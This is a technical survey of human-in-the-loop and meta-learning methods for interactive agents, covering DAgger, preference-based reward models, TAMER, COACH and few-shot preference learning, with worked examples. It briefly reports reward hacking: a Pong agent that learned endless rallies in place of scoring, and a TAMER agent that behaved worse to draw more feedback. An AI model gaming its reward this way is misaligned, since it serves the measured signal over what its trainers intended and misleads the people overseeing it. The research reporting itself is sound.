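# Human-in-the-loop meta-learning: how interactive agents learn from user feedback and preferences

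## Learning from stored labels and learning from a person who is present

Human-in-the-loop learning is machine learning in which people keep teaching a program while it works. A person may rate what the program just did, pick the better of two attempts, briefly take control, or merely react, and the program changes its later behaviour. Researchers have trained robots, game players, recommender systems and language-model assistants this way. Meta-learning, a neighbouring field, trains a program in advance on many tasks or many people so that it can learn a new one from little data. The two fields meet in interactive agents, which take one action after another and have to find out quickly what a particular person wants.

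In most machine learning, no person is present while the model learns. In passive supervised labelling, people label a fixed set of examples beforehand, and engineers fit a model to them without further contact with the labellers. The same method can train an agent. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a small drone that learned to follow a forest trail from a hiker's recordings. The hiker wore cameras, each image was labelled with the hiker's walking direction, and a neural network learned to predict the direction from the image. This is behavioural cloning, which is supervised learning on recorded demonstrations. The drone flew down the trail without needing anyone to walk beside it.

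Active learning lets the learner choose only which examples to have labelled. A program that sorts animal photographs and confuses foxes with dogs can ask about those and skip the horses. It can reach higher accuracy from fewer labels this way, as Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues note in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (2022). The program's questions don't change the collection of photographs.

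In interactive learning, even the collection of examples is not fixed, because the learner's own behaviour produces the situations people judge. Celemin and colleagues compare it to coaching tennis. A few instructions will teach someone to open a door, but a tennis coach has to watch the student's stroke and correct it. This is harder for the teacher, who is inconsistent, makes mistakes, and has to adjust to a learner that keeps changing.

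### How small errors compound

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so mistakes can lead an agent that learned only from recordings into situations that nobody recorded. An image classifier does not have this problem, because misclassifying one photograph does not make the next one harder.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show how much harm this drift can do. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and a cloned policy departs from the expert's action with probability e in the situations the expert meets. Its total loss can then exceed the expert's by as much as T²e, because it makes about Te mistakes, and after a mistake it may reach situations absent from the recordings, where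 it can get every remaining step wrong, up to T of them.

With e = 0.01 and T = 100, separate errors would come to one mistake on average. The bound T²e comes to 100, which is every step of the task, so it rules out nothing. A less extreme figure comes from a sequence-prediction example that Ross and colleagues cite. The learner predicts each item from the one before; in training it sees the correct previous item, and in use it sees its own previous guess. In effect each slip puts it on the wrong track until another slip puts it back. The expected number of mistakes is

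$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2e)^{T+1}}{4e}+\frac{1}{2}$$

which for these numbers is about 29. Over ten steps it is about 0.5. A sequence ten times as long has some 55 times as many mistakes.

The remedy in the same paper is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The expert first demonstrates the task, and the learner fits a policy to the demonstrations. Then the learner's policy runs, and the expert supplies the right action for each state it reaches. The learner adds these state-action pairs to the earlier ones and fits a new policy to the full dataset, and the cycle repeats. In early rounds the expert can control some of the steps, so that a poor policy visits fewer states that will soon be irrelevant.

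Ross and colleagues proved that the extra cost then grows as uTe, plus a constant, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If a mistake loses one step, u is 1 and the example's bound falls from 100 to about 1. If recovery takes twenty steps, the bound is about 20. If recovery is impossible, u can be as large as T, which returns the bound to 100. The proof also requires enough rounds of training and a suitably shaped loss function. In this bound, e is instead the error of the best available policy over the states that the successive learners reached, which may well be larger than 0.01.

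In a test of DAgger on a kart-racing game, a human expert supplied the steering. Cloning did not improve with more laps of data, because the expert's laps were all much alike and none included a recovery from the edge of the track. After 15 rounds of DAgger, at one lap per round, the kart no longer fell off the track. In a Mario game, the expert was a planning program, and the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped from a good distance away, so its recordings contained no examples of getting unstuck.

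Later theory has narrowed the case for interaction. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the quadratic growth is partly an artefact of how the learner scores its errors. Cloning also achieves linear growth in T if the expert always acts the same way in the same state and the learner minimises the logarithmic loss (minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action), can represent the expert's policy exactly, and uses the same parameters at every step. Under these conditions, no interactive method can beat cloning without further assumptions. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

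Human teachers rarely meet those conditions. They often perceive more than the robot's sensors record, so the robot could not reproduce their policy even with unlimited data. Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) suggest that compounding errors probably come more from this kind of mismatch than from a shortage of data. People also make mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert whose actions are replaced by noise a fraction η of the time. To match the clean expert from recordings alone, the learner needs a number of demonstrations that grows as (1−η)^−(T+2), where T is the number of steps. With a fifth of the actions corrupted over 100 steps, that factor exceeds seven billion. If the learner can query the same noisy expert in the states it reaches itself, the number grows only polynomially with T. This is the strongest theoretical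 reason to want the teacher present, although the noise studied is random and, in the main results, known to the learner, whereas a person's errors may be systematic.

DAgger needs continual access to the expert, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out. According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), constant switching between the person's actions and the policy's also makes the machine oscillate, and the person then struggles to give useful corrections. One variant, HG-DAgger, lets the person decide when to intervene, taking over when things look unsafe and handing back control afterwards. Another option is to replace the person. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained two small coding agents with a larger language model as the teacher. The teacher took over some turns at random and supplied its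 own action for every turn. The two students solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the problems in a standard set of real software issues, 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points above the best competing training method. That method also trained on states the student had reached, so the gain is evidence for DAgger's way of mixing teacher and student, and only indirectly for interaction itself.

### Rewards, and where they come from

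DAgger assumes a teacher who knows the right action, but people can often recognise good behaviour without being able to produce it. For example, a person can't demonstrate a backflip in the body of a one-legged simulated robot, but can tell which of two attempts looks more like a backflip. To use such judgments, the agent needs a reward, a number it is trained to maximise over time.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains reinforcement learning with the example of a thermostat, which observes the room's temperature and turns the heater on or off. Its reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. One possible policy is to turn the heater on below 70°F and off above it. Reinforcement learning starts from a more or less random policy and adjusts it by trial and error to get more reward.

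A designer can write down the thermostat's reward in one line. No one can do that for a graceful backflip or a helpful answer, so researchers fit a reward model: a learned function that predicts how much a person would approve of a behaviour. The usual data are preference comparisons, in which a person chooses the better of two behaviours or answers. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives behaviours A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that the person picks A is

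$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The formula gives a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73, that the person picks A. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B. An unexpected choice therefore changes the scores more than an expected one. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73, because only the difference counts. Because a raw score means nothing by itself, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by its predictions on fresh comparisons and by the behaviour it leads to.

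The model is a convenient simplification. It puts everything a person values on a single scale and assumes that people contradict their own scores more often when the scores are close. It also does not represent differences between people. If half of a group firmly prefers A and the other half firmly prefers B, the best fit to the pooled answers gives A and B equal scores, which does not match anyone's preference.

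Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) combined these ideas at scale in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. While their agent acted in simulated robot tasks and Atari games, people compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long. At the same time, a reward model learned from the comparisons, and the agent trained on the predicted reward. To allow for careless answers, the researchers assumed that one answer in ten was random, which lowers the 0.73 above to 0.71 and caps any predicted probability at 95%. With 700 comparisons, the agent performed nearly as well on the robot tasks as it did when trained on the true reward. It learned the backflip from less than an hour of one author's comparisons.

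They also tried active learning, fitting several reward models and asking about the clips on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks this did worse than choosing clips at random. In another test, relevant to stored labels, they used simulated answers in place of people and took all the comparisons from the beginning of training. Results were poor. In Pong the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score any, and played endless rallies. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured reward in a way the designers did not want. The reward model had learned from early, clumsy play and then had to rate play unlike anything in its data, the same problem that made the cloned kart fall.

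### Acting on a hidden state

A thermostat can read everything it needs from its sensor. An agent that works with a person usually cannot observe what matters most, such as what the person wants or how far the person trusts the machine. The standard model of this problem is the partially observable decision process, in which the agent never sees the state of the world. It receives observations that depend on that state and acts on a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. After every observation, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule.

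Suppose an assistant does not know whether a user wants short or long answers and considers both equally likely. It gives a long answer, and the user frowns. If users who want short answers frown at long ones 70% of the time, and users who want long answers frown at them 20% of the time, the probability that this user wants short answers rises to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.10), or about 78%. A second frown raises it to about 92%. The assistant can also use this probability to decide when to ask the user. If a wrong guess carries a penalty of 10 and a question carries a penalty of 1, the assistant should ask after one frown, when the expected penalty for guessing is 2.2, but not after two, when it is below 0.8.

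All of this depends on the frown rates, which model a person who may change. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) lists the teacher's knowledge and exhaustion among the factors that affect feedback. A tired user may frown at everything. Users' preferences also change over time, which is known as preference drift, and an agent that treats the hidden state as fixed will grow more certain of a preference the user no longer has.

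### Two loops

An agent that starts from nothing with each new person needs a lot of that person's time. Meta-learning is meant to reduce that time by using two nested loops. The inner loop adapts the agent to one task or person, and the outer loop runs over many tasks or people to improve how the inner loop adapts.

In the gradient form the outer loop learns a good starting point. The best-known method is MAML, from *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017). Write θ for the model's parameters, L_i for the loss on person i and α for the size of a learning step. The inner loop takes a step, or a few, on that person's data:

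$$\theta_i=\theta-\alpha\nabla L_i(\theta)$$

The outer loop then chooses the starting point θ to make the losses after adaptation, L_i(θ_i), small on average.

MAML's outer loop picks the starting point that works best after one step of feedback, and that point can be far from the average of what people want. In a toy example, the model is a single number. Ann wants it at 0, and her feedback is so strong that one step always lands exactly there. Bob wants it at 10, but his feedback is weak, so one step covers only a tenth of the remaining distance. Ordinary training on both people's losses settles at about 0.9, close to Ann's target, because her loss is steeper. MAML chooses 10 as the start, because one step will reach Ann's target from anywhere, while Bob is best served by a model that already starts at his.

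In the other form, adaptation happens in memory and the parameters stay fixed. The standard example is RL², which Duan and colleagues introduced in 2016. It uses a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from step to step and receives its own past actions and rewards along with each new observation. The network keeps this state through several attempts at the same task and clears it only when the task changes. The outer loop is ordinary reinforcement learning on the total reward over all the attempts, so it favours networks that use the early attempts to identify the task. The internal state comes to function as a belief about the hidden state, which here is the identity of the task. In-context learning, in which a language model changes its behaviour within a conversation without changing its weights, has the same structure. The adaptation is lost when the conversation ends unless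 another part of the system has saved it.

Researchers in this area use the word "meta-learning" loosely. Some systems, such as few-shot preference learning and MIND MELD, are meta-learners in the strict sense, with an outer loop that trained the inner one. Others, such as TAMER and COACH, only learn online, updating as feedback arrives by a rule that their designers wrote by hand. An online learner may still be quick, but its speed comes from a simple task or a good algorithm rather than from practice on earlier people.

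### What to ask of an interactive learner

Systems called "human in the loop" can have very little in common, and five questions help distinguish them. The first is what kind of signal the person gives. In evaluative feedback, the person judges what the agent just did without indicating what it should have done. In a comparison, the person chooses between options, and a choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information. In a correction, the person shows or describes the better action, which requires more skill. A steering correction, for example, carries more information than a choice between two clips, but only if the person can drive. Implicit feedback is inferred from the person's behaviour or body, without any rating.

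*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) sorts systems by the component that receives the feedback. Depending on that component, the same "bad" can lower a reward, change the policy directly, or steer the agent's exploration elsewhere. Someone also has to decide which action the feedback refers to, since people respond late and sometimes mean a whole stretch of behaviour.

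What an agent learns from feedback can be stored in its weights, in a separate reward model, in a written note about the user, or only in the current conversation. The location determines how long the lesson lasts and whether it affects other users.

Feedback loops run at different speeds. A trainer who sees the effect of a remark within a second can try another. Users also teach the agent when their reactions enter a training run the following month, though they probably don't know it.

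Human teachers also adjust to what they see the learner do. When the person and the agent each change in response to the other, the process is called co-adaptation. Experiments can easily miss it because many use a simulated person, which is inexpensive to use and never tires, but adapts to the agent only if programmed to.

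## Praise and blame from a live trainer: TAMER and COACH

The simplest way to give evaluative feedback is to press one key when the agent does well and another when it does badly. TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, learns from only these key presses. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) assumed that an attentive trainer considers an action's consequences before praising it. If so, the agent can treat each press as a label on what it just did, and doesn't have to work out the long-term value of its actions, which is the hard part of ordinary reinforcement learning.

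A TAMER agent uses these labels to fit a reward model, Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the trainer's approval of action a in state s. The agent maximises only the next approval, not the sum of all future ones. If it predicted 0.2 and the trainer gives 1, the error is 0.8, and the agent adjusts the model's weights a little to reduce it. The agent doesn't adjust the weights when the trainer gives no feedback, since the trainer may have looked away or left satisfied. It usually doesn't need to experiment at random, because enough blame pushes an action's predicted approval below that of an alternative, which the agent tries next.

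### Which action the praise was for

Knox and Stone's first test was Tetris, where the agent placed less than one piece per second, so a trainer could judge each placement. Their second was Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car rocks between two hills until it has the momentum to reach the top. The agent chose a new action about every 150 milliseconds, but people need at least 200 milliseconds to react, so a trainer could not respond to one action before the agent chose the next.

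TAMER divides the credit among recent steps according to the probability that each was the one the trainer meant. If f(x) is the probability density of a reaction delay of x seconds, the step that lasted from t₂ to t₁ seconds ago gets the share

$$c=\int_{t_1}^{t_2} f(x)\,dx$$

For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. Suppose a press arrives just as a step ends. That step began 0.15 seconds ago, so it gets no credit. The step before it ran from 0.30 to 0.15 seconds ago, and 0.10 seconds of it fall inside the 0.4-second window, so it gets 25%. The two steps before that get 37.5% each. The agent blends the features of these steps in those proportions, compares the predicted approval of the blend with the actual press, and corrects the weights.

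Nine people trained Tetris agents. After two practice runs, their agents cleared an average of 66 lines in the third game, reaching that level sooner than any earlier learning method. Search methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. In Mountain Car, which had 19 trainers, an agent's performance depended heavily on its trainer. Agents with the five best trainers beat a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm throughout, while agents with the five worst did somewhat worse than its better-tuned version. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), which replaced the linear model with a neural network, nine people trained agents to play an Atari bowling game. After 15 minutes, every agent matched or beat its trainer's own average score.

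### Standards that rise with the learner

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers would expect more of an agent as it improved, but they did not test this. Other researchers had noticed that trainers gave less feedback as training went on, but fatigue could also explain that decline.

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment designed to tell these explanations apart. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After every step, the worker set a slider between −50 and 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to treats and 0 meaning doing nothing.

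The dog followed a script for three episodes rather than really learning. In the last episode, every worker saw the same "alright" behaviour, a detour that avoided the green squares but took longer than necessary. Only the first two episodes differed. In those, the dog walked straight through the green in the improving condition, took the same detour in the steady condition, and took the shortest route that avoided the green in the degrading condition. Before training, the workers also heard that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good", and saw examples of each.

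The researchers compared the scores for the first step of the last episode. The mean was 9.8 in the improving condition (median 24), −18.3 in the steady condition (median −23.5) and −10.8 in the degrading condition (median −18). The improving condition differed from each of the others at the 1% level. The same step from the same square tended to earn praise from people who were used to the dog behaving badly and blame from everyone else. Everyone had already watched two episodes, so tiredness does not explain the difference. MacGlashan and colleagues do not state how many workers took part, and what the workers were told about the dog may have influenced them as much as what they saw it do.

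Feedback of this kind is policy-dependent: it depends on what the learner usually does as well as on the action. The natural measure of "better than usual" is the advantage. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then carries on with its current policy, and V(s) the total it can expect if it acts as usual from the start. Then

$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

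MacGlashan and colleagues propose the advantage as a model of human feedback, but their data only partly fit it. An action the dog always takes has an advantage of 0, so the steady dog should have scored about 0 and the degrading dog should have scored worst. Instead, the steady dog had the lowest mean, although the difference between the two was not significant. The workers may have judged the dog against both its habits and what it ought to do.

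### When the praise fades

A single junction on the dog's route shows why this causes trouble for TAMER. Crossing the flower bed is worth 0, a detour is worth 6, and a short clean path is worth 10. The trainer scores each choice by its value minus the average value of the dog's recent choices. At first the dog takes the detour one time in six and otherwise crosses the flower bed, so its average is 1 and the detour scores 5. As the dog takes the detour more often, the average rises and the detour's score falls to 3 and then to 1. The dog then discovers the short path, and praise for that fades in the same way.

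In the table, two learners receive the same scores. The first is the simplest form of TAMER, which predicts approval of a route by averaging the route's scores so far. The second is COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which MacGlashan and colleagues designed for policy-dependent feedback. COACH changes its preference for the chosen route by 0.1 × score × (1 − the route's current share).

| Route taken | Share of recent choices | Trainer's score | TAMER: predicted approval of this route | COACH: change in preference for this route |
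|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 1/6 | +5 | 5.0 | +0.42 |
| Detour | 1/2 | +3 | 4.0 | +0.15 |
| Detour | 5/6 | +1 | 3.0 | +0.02 |
| Short path | almost 0 | +4 | 4.0 | +0.40 |
| Short path | 1/4 | +3 | 3.5 | +0.23 |
| Short path | 1/2 | +2 | 3.0 | +0.10 |
| Short path | 3/4 | +1 | 2.5 | +0.03 |

At the end, TAMER predicts 2.5 for the short path and 3.0 for the detour, so it goes back to the detour, although the trainer gave the short path nothing but praise. A version of TAMER that moves its prediction halfway towards each new score switches at the same point. The trainer must now scold the dog for taking the detour to get it back on the short path, which it had already learned to take. COACH's policy moves towards the short path in smaller and smaller steps, and stops changing when the praise stops.

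### COACH's update

COACH does not store a model of the trainer's approval. It changes the policy itself, whose parameters θ give each action a probability π(a|s). At every time step t it makes two calculations:

$$e\leftarrow\lambda e+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{t-d}\mid s_{t-d})$$

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha f e$$

The gradient in the first line is the direction in which to move the parameters to make an action more likely. COACH computes it for the action taken d steps ago, to allow for the trainer's reaction time. It then shrinks a running total e, the eligibility trace, by a factor λ between 0 and 1 and adds the new gradient, so older actions count less than recent ones. In the second line, the trainer's feedback f and a learning rate α set how far the parameters move along the trace. Praise makes the recent actions more likely, and blame makes them less likely.

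This is a policy-gradient step, a standard way to improve a policy by small changes toward more reward. Actor-critic methods usually learn a second component, the critic, which estimates how much better or worse things went than expected. COACH replaces the critic with the trainer. The trainer can give either Q or the advantage, because subtracting V, which is the same for every action, doesn't change the update's average direction.

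If the feedback equals one of these quantities on average, COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. This is hard for a trainer, who has to keep up with a changing policy and can only judge it by watching. In two text-classification experiments in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), one with crowdworkers and one with computer science students, participants thought a system was becoming more accurate when it was not. A COACH trainer who made the same mistake would stop praising too early.

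The convergence argument also has a gap because it concerns discounted reward, in which later rewards count for less, while COACH's update leaves out the discount. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, give an example in which an agent should go left for a larger, later reward unless each step of delay cuts a reward's value by more than 40%. COACH would go left regardless. Their variant, E-COACH, weights each update by the discount. They prove that it converges for trainers who give the task's own reward, mark each action right or wrong, or give the advantage, as long as the trainer is consistent.

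MacGlashan and colleagues used simulated trainers to compare the algorithms on a small grid, running each combination of algorithm and trainer 99 times. With a trainer who judged actions by a fixed standard, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. With advantage feedback, COACH did best, and 29% of the TAMER runs failed to improve in 100 episodes. That figure may not hold for the original TAMER, because the study used a simplified version that added up feedback instead of fitting a model to it.

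### Trials on a robot

The physical trials used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose one of five actions every 33 milliseconds. One of the paper's authors trained it with a Nintendo Wii controller that could send +1, +4 or −1. COACH linked each press to what the robot had done six steps, or about 0.2 seconds, earlier. The right delay depends on the trainer and the task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends COACH to deep neural networks, a delay of just over a second worked.

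The presses also differed in how far back they assigned credit. For +1 and −1, λ was 0.95, which halves an action's credit about every half second. For +4, λ was 0.9999, which halves it about every four minutes. The trainer taught each behaviour in less than two minutes, so a +4 press could reinforce almost everything the robot had done in the session.

COACH learned all five behaviours with the same settings. Three were simple reactions to a pink ball, such as following it, and a fourth was going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder. For the fifth, going to the cylinder, the trainer borrowed a technique from animal training. Once the robot had learned to follow the ball, the trainer used the ball to lure it to the cylinder and pressed +4 to reinforce the whole approach. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

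TAMER learned only the three simple reactions, and it tended to forget earlier behaviors as it learned new ones. In one test, the trainer gave it many rapid rewards for staying still in front of the ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but when the trainer rewarded it once, it drove forward. The single reward was much less than TAMER had predicted, so its prediction for staying still fell below its prediction for moving forward.

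The only trainer had helped to design COACH and deliberately let the praise fade. The trials are good evidence that COACH can learn from this style of teaching, but weak evidence about how it would work for ordinary users.

### What a press of the button means

The most literal reading of praise, as a reward to accumulate, has lost the most support. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the rejection of this reading the central theoretical contribution of this line of research. In the grid test, a standard reward-maximising algorithm that was praised for each correct step learned to put off reaching the goal, because the praise stopped there.

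TAMER avoids this trap by using only the next approval, and dozens of people have trained agents with it, including some who could not program. Knox and Stone also noted that the predictions need not be accurate as long as they rank the actions correctly. Shah and colleagues add that in any state the action with the largest advantage is the best choice, so TAMER would choose well even from policy-dependent feedback if its model kept up as the feedback changed. That is difficult in cases like the junction example, where the scores for the detour and the short path date from different stages of training. TAMER had trouble with advantage feedback in Shah and colleagues' grid test. A model of approval can also reduce the need for a live trainer. In *GUIDE* (2024), a network learns to predict the trainers' continuous feedback and later provides it in their place.

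*Policy Shaping* (2013) introduced a third reading in a method named Advise, which treats feedback as direct evidence about which action is right. If the trainer is correct with probability C, and an action has received Δ more "right" than "wrong" labels, the probability that it is a good action is

$$P=\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta}+(1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With C = 0.8 and Δ = 2, this comes to 94%. Fading praise does no harm here, because a missing label subtracts nothing from Δ. A trainer who first praises the detour as an improvement and later scolds the agent for it is harder to handle, because each early "right" takes one "wrong" to cancel.

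All these methods need a way to interpret silence, whose meaning varies between trainers. SABL, a method by Loftin and colleagues, estimates how often a particular trainer gives explicit praise or blame. Suppose one trainer praises 80% of correct actions and never scolds, while another scolds 80% of mistakes and never praises. If right and wrong actions are equally common, an action met with silence has a 17% chance of being right with the first trainer and an 83% chance with the second. According to Zhang and colleagues, a trainer's style can depend on experience with pets, and experimenters have changed what silence means just by changing the instructions. SABL and Advise still assume that the trainer's standard stays fixed.

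Other studies also suggest that people adjust to the learner. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), 104 pairs of people played a teaching game through written messages. Teachers began by describing what mattered in the task, then moved to judging the learner's play as the learner's score rose. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an experiment in which a TAMER agent deliberately behaved worse whenever feedback slowed down. It got more feedback but performed worse overall. The type of feedback matters too. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Bignold, Cruz and colleagues had ten people judge an agent's actions and ten others recommend actions. Those who recommended actions were more accurate and kept going longer, so praise may decline partly because judging is dull.

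Recent studies with people test only indirectly whether trainers' standards change as the learner improves. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants rated a fixed set of recorded behaviour, so there was no improving learner to raise their standards. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, reanalysed the feedback of 50 people who had each trained GUIDE agents for five or ten minutes in three simulated games. The same person often gave very different scores to nearly identical stretches of behaviour at least 100 steps apart. Ji and Chen attribute this to shifting expectations, with trainers praising exploration early on but later wanting results. Lapses of attention could produce the same differences, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations.

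Ji and Chen's remedy is to compare only scores given within the same five seconds. If a score is roughly the value of the behaviour minus the trainer's current standard, subtracting two scores cancels the standard. Each window of ten scores yields 45 preference comparisons, which are used to train a reward model that guides the agent after the person leaves. With feedback from the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests, this method beat GUIDE's direct prediction of scores in all three games. With feedback from all 50 people, it fell slightly behind GUIDE in one game until Ji and Chen had the 50 reward models vote on each comparison. Performance dropped when they removed the five-second limit, which suggests that a trainer's standard is steadier over a few seconds than over a whole session.

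## Learning a new goal from a handful of comparisons: few-shot preference learning

A reward model trained from scratch needs many comparisons. Christiano and colleagues needed about 700 for simple simulated movements, and handling objects takes far more. PEBBLE, a leading method from 2021, used up to 50,000 to learn one tabletop task. At five seconds per comparison, a person would need almost 70 hours, so in such experiments a program usually makes the comparisons instead, using the task's true reward.

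Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, reduced the number of comparisons needed by reusing data from earlier tasks. For example, a robot's data on opening windows and drawers should help it learn to open a door. They pre-trained a reward model on comparisons from old tasks so that a few new ones would adapt it to a new goal. The person still only picks the better of two short clips. The agent stores what it learns in the reward model's weights, and then in a policy that it trains on the predicted reward.

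### Practising on old tasks

Pre-training needs a set of comparisons for each old task. The main experiments used Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Hejna and Sadigh took ten of these tasks and varied the positions of the objects to get 25 versions of each. For every version, they ran the benchmark's ready-made controller with a little noise in its actions. They added runs by controllers for other versions and other tasks, plus a few random runs, so that the data contained bad behaviour as well as good. They then drew 6,000 pairs of 25-step clips for each version and marked the clip with more true reward as the better one. This produced 1.5 million comparisons without any human labelling.

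The method can also work without the old rewards. If engineers have only the old policies, they can treat behaviour from a task's own policy as better for that task than behaviour from any other policy. Hejna and Sadigh suggest this but did not use it in their experiments.

The reward model, with parameters ψ, scores every step of a clip and adds up the scores. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two totals into a probability, and L(ψ, D) is the usual loss, averaged over the comparisons in a data set D. The outer loop is MAML, and it looks for the starting point

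$$\psi^*=\arg\min_\psi\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(\psi-\alpha\nabla_\psi L(\psi,D_i),\,D_i\big)$$

D_i is the set of comparisons from old task i, N is the number of old tasks, and α is again the size of a learning step. In practice, the model adapted on 32 comparisons at a time and was scored on 32 others. The outer loop learned the step sizes as well as the starting point.

### Adapting to a new answer

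A toy reward model with two weights shows what one inner update does. The first weight is the reward for having the gripper near a window's handle, and the second is the reward for each unit the window slides to the right. All the pre-training tasks required the robot to reach for a handle, but some windows slid left and others right, so the weights are 2 and 0 after pre-training.

The new goal is to slide the window left. In clip A it moves one unit left, in clip B one unit right, and in both the gripper is at the handle. Both clips score 2, so the model gives each a probability of 0.5. The person picks A. The gradient of the loss is minus the probability given to the wrong clip, times the difference between the clips' features:

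$$-0.5\times\big[(1,-1)-(1,1)\big]=(0,1)$$

With α = 0.5, the new weights are

$$(2,0)-0.5\times(0,1)=(2,-0.5)$$

Clip A now scores 2.5 and clip B scores 1.5, so the predicted probability of A rises to 0.73. A second step on the same answer raises it to 0.82. The first weight is still 2, so the robot doesn't have to relearn to reach for the handle.

The real model was a neural network, and it took up to 40 such steps, stopping when it predicted 95% of the person's answers. If it fell short, an ordinary optimiser continued the training. After every round of questions, Hejna and Sadigh reset the model to its pre-trained weights and adapted it again to all the answers so far. The outer loop had prepared the model to learn quickly from those weights, while the kind of answers it received kept changing as the robot's behaviour improved. In their tests, a version without the reset generally did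 better than PEBBLE but worse than the full method.

They picked the first round of clip pairs at random. After that, they chose pairs on which three reward models disagreed, much as Christiano and colleagues had. If the models put the probability that the user prefers clip A at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, either answer will contradict at least one model's prediction. If all three put it at 0.5, the models are unsure but agree, so the pair is a poor choice by this rule.

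Only the reward model is pre-trained. For each new task, soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, trains a policy from scratch on stored experience. The current reward model rescores that experience before each update, so a new answer also changes the rewards for what the robot did earlier.

### Results with simulated answers

Hejna and Sadigh tested the method on six Meta-World tasks outside the original ten, using a twentieth as many comparisons as PEBBLE's largest budgets. The robot got 200 comparisons each for closing a window and closing a door, 500 each for unlocking a door and pressing a button, 1,000 for opening a drawer and 2,500 for a sweeping task. A program gave all the answers. The robot reached a success rate near 100% on almost all the tasks, and it matched an agent trained on the true reward on all but the button task. PEBBLE learned no useful policy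 from the same number of comparisons, and with twenty times as many it only matched the few-shot method. Halving the few-shot budget made little difference on three of the tasks.

The factor of 20 counts only the new comparisons, not the 1.5 million from old tasks. Those took no human time here because a simulator supplied the rewards, but a household robot would have no such record of past comparisons. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) objects that some methods for reducing the amount of feedback needed assume there is past feedback to reuse. Its method starts from a prior guess at the reward and uses people's comparisons to learn a correction.

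Hejna and Sadigh also tested policies on a physical robot arm, a Franka Panda. They trained these policies in simulation without human teachers, using 200 simulated answers for reaching a point and 2,000 for pushing a block. The table gives the arm's average final distance from the goal.

| Task | Few-shot method | PEBBLE | Distance that counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, first goal | 6.1 cm | 10.5 cm | 2.5 cm |
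| Reach, second goal | 5.6 cm | 12.9 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Push, first goal | 18.8 cm | 28.0 cm | 5 cm |
| Push, second goal | 5.6 cm | 17.3 cm | 5 cm |

The few-shot method came closer every time, but its average result missed the researchers' own standard for success on each of the four goals. For pushing, they trained only two policies per goal, and the results for the first goal varied by almost as much as their average. These trials test whether the learned behaviour carries over from simulation to a real arm, and they provide no evidence about people teaching one.

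### Results with people

Four people, all already familiar with robot learning or preference learning, provided the answers in the tests with human feedback. One of them, an expert user, worked through four simulated tasks, with budgets of 36 comparisons for moving a point to a goal, 48 for reaching with a simple arm, 64 for closing a window and 100 for closing a door. The expert trained four policies side by side, two with each method, and finished answering after about 22 minutes on the easiest task and an hour on the hardest.

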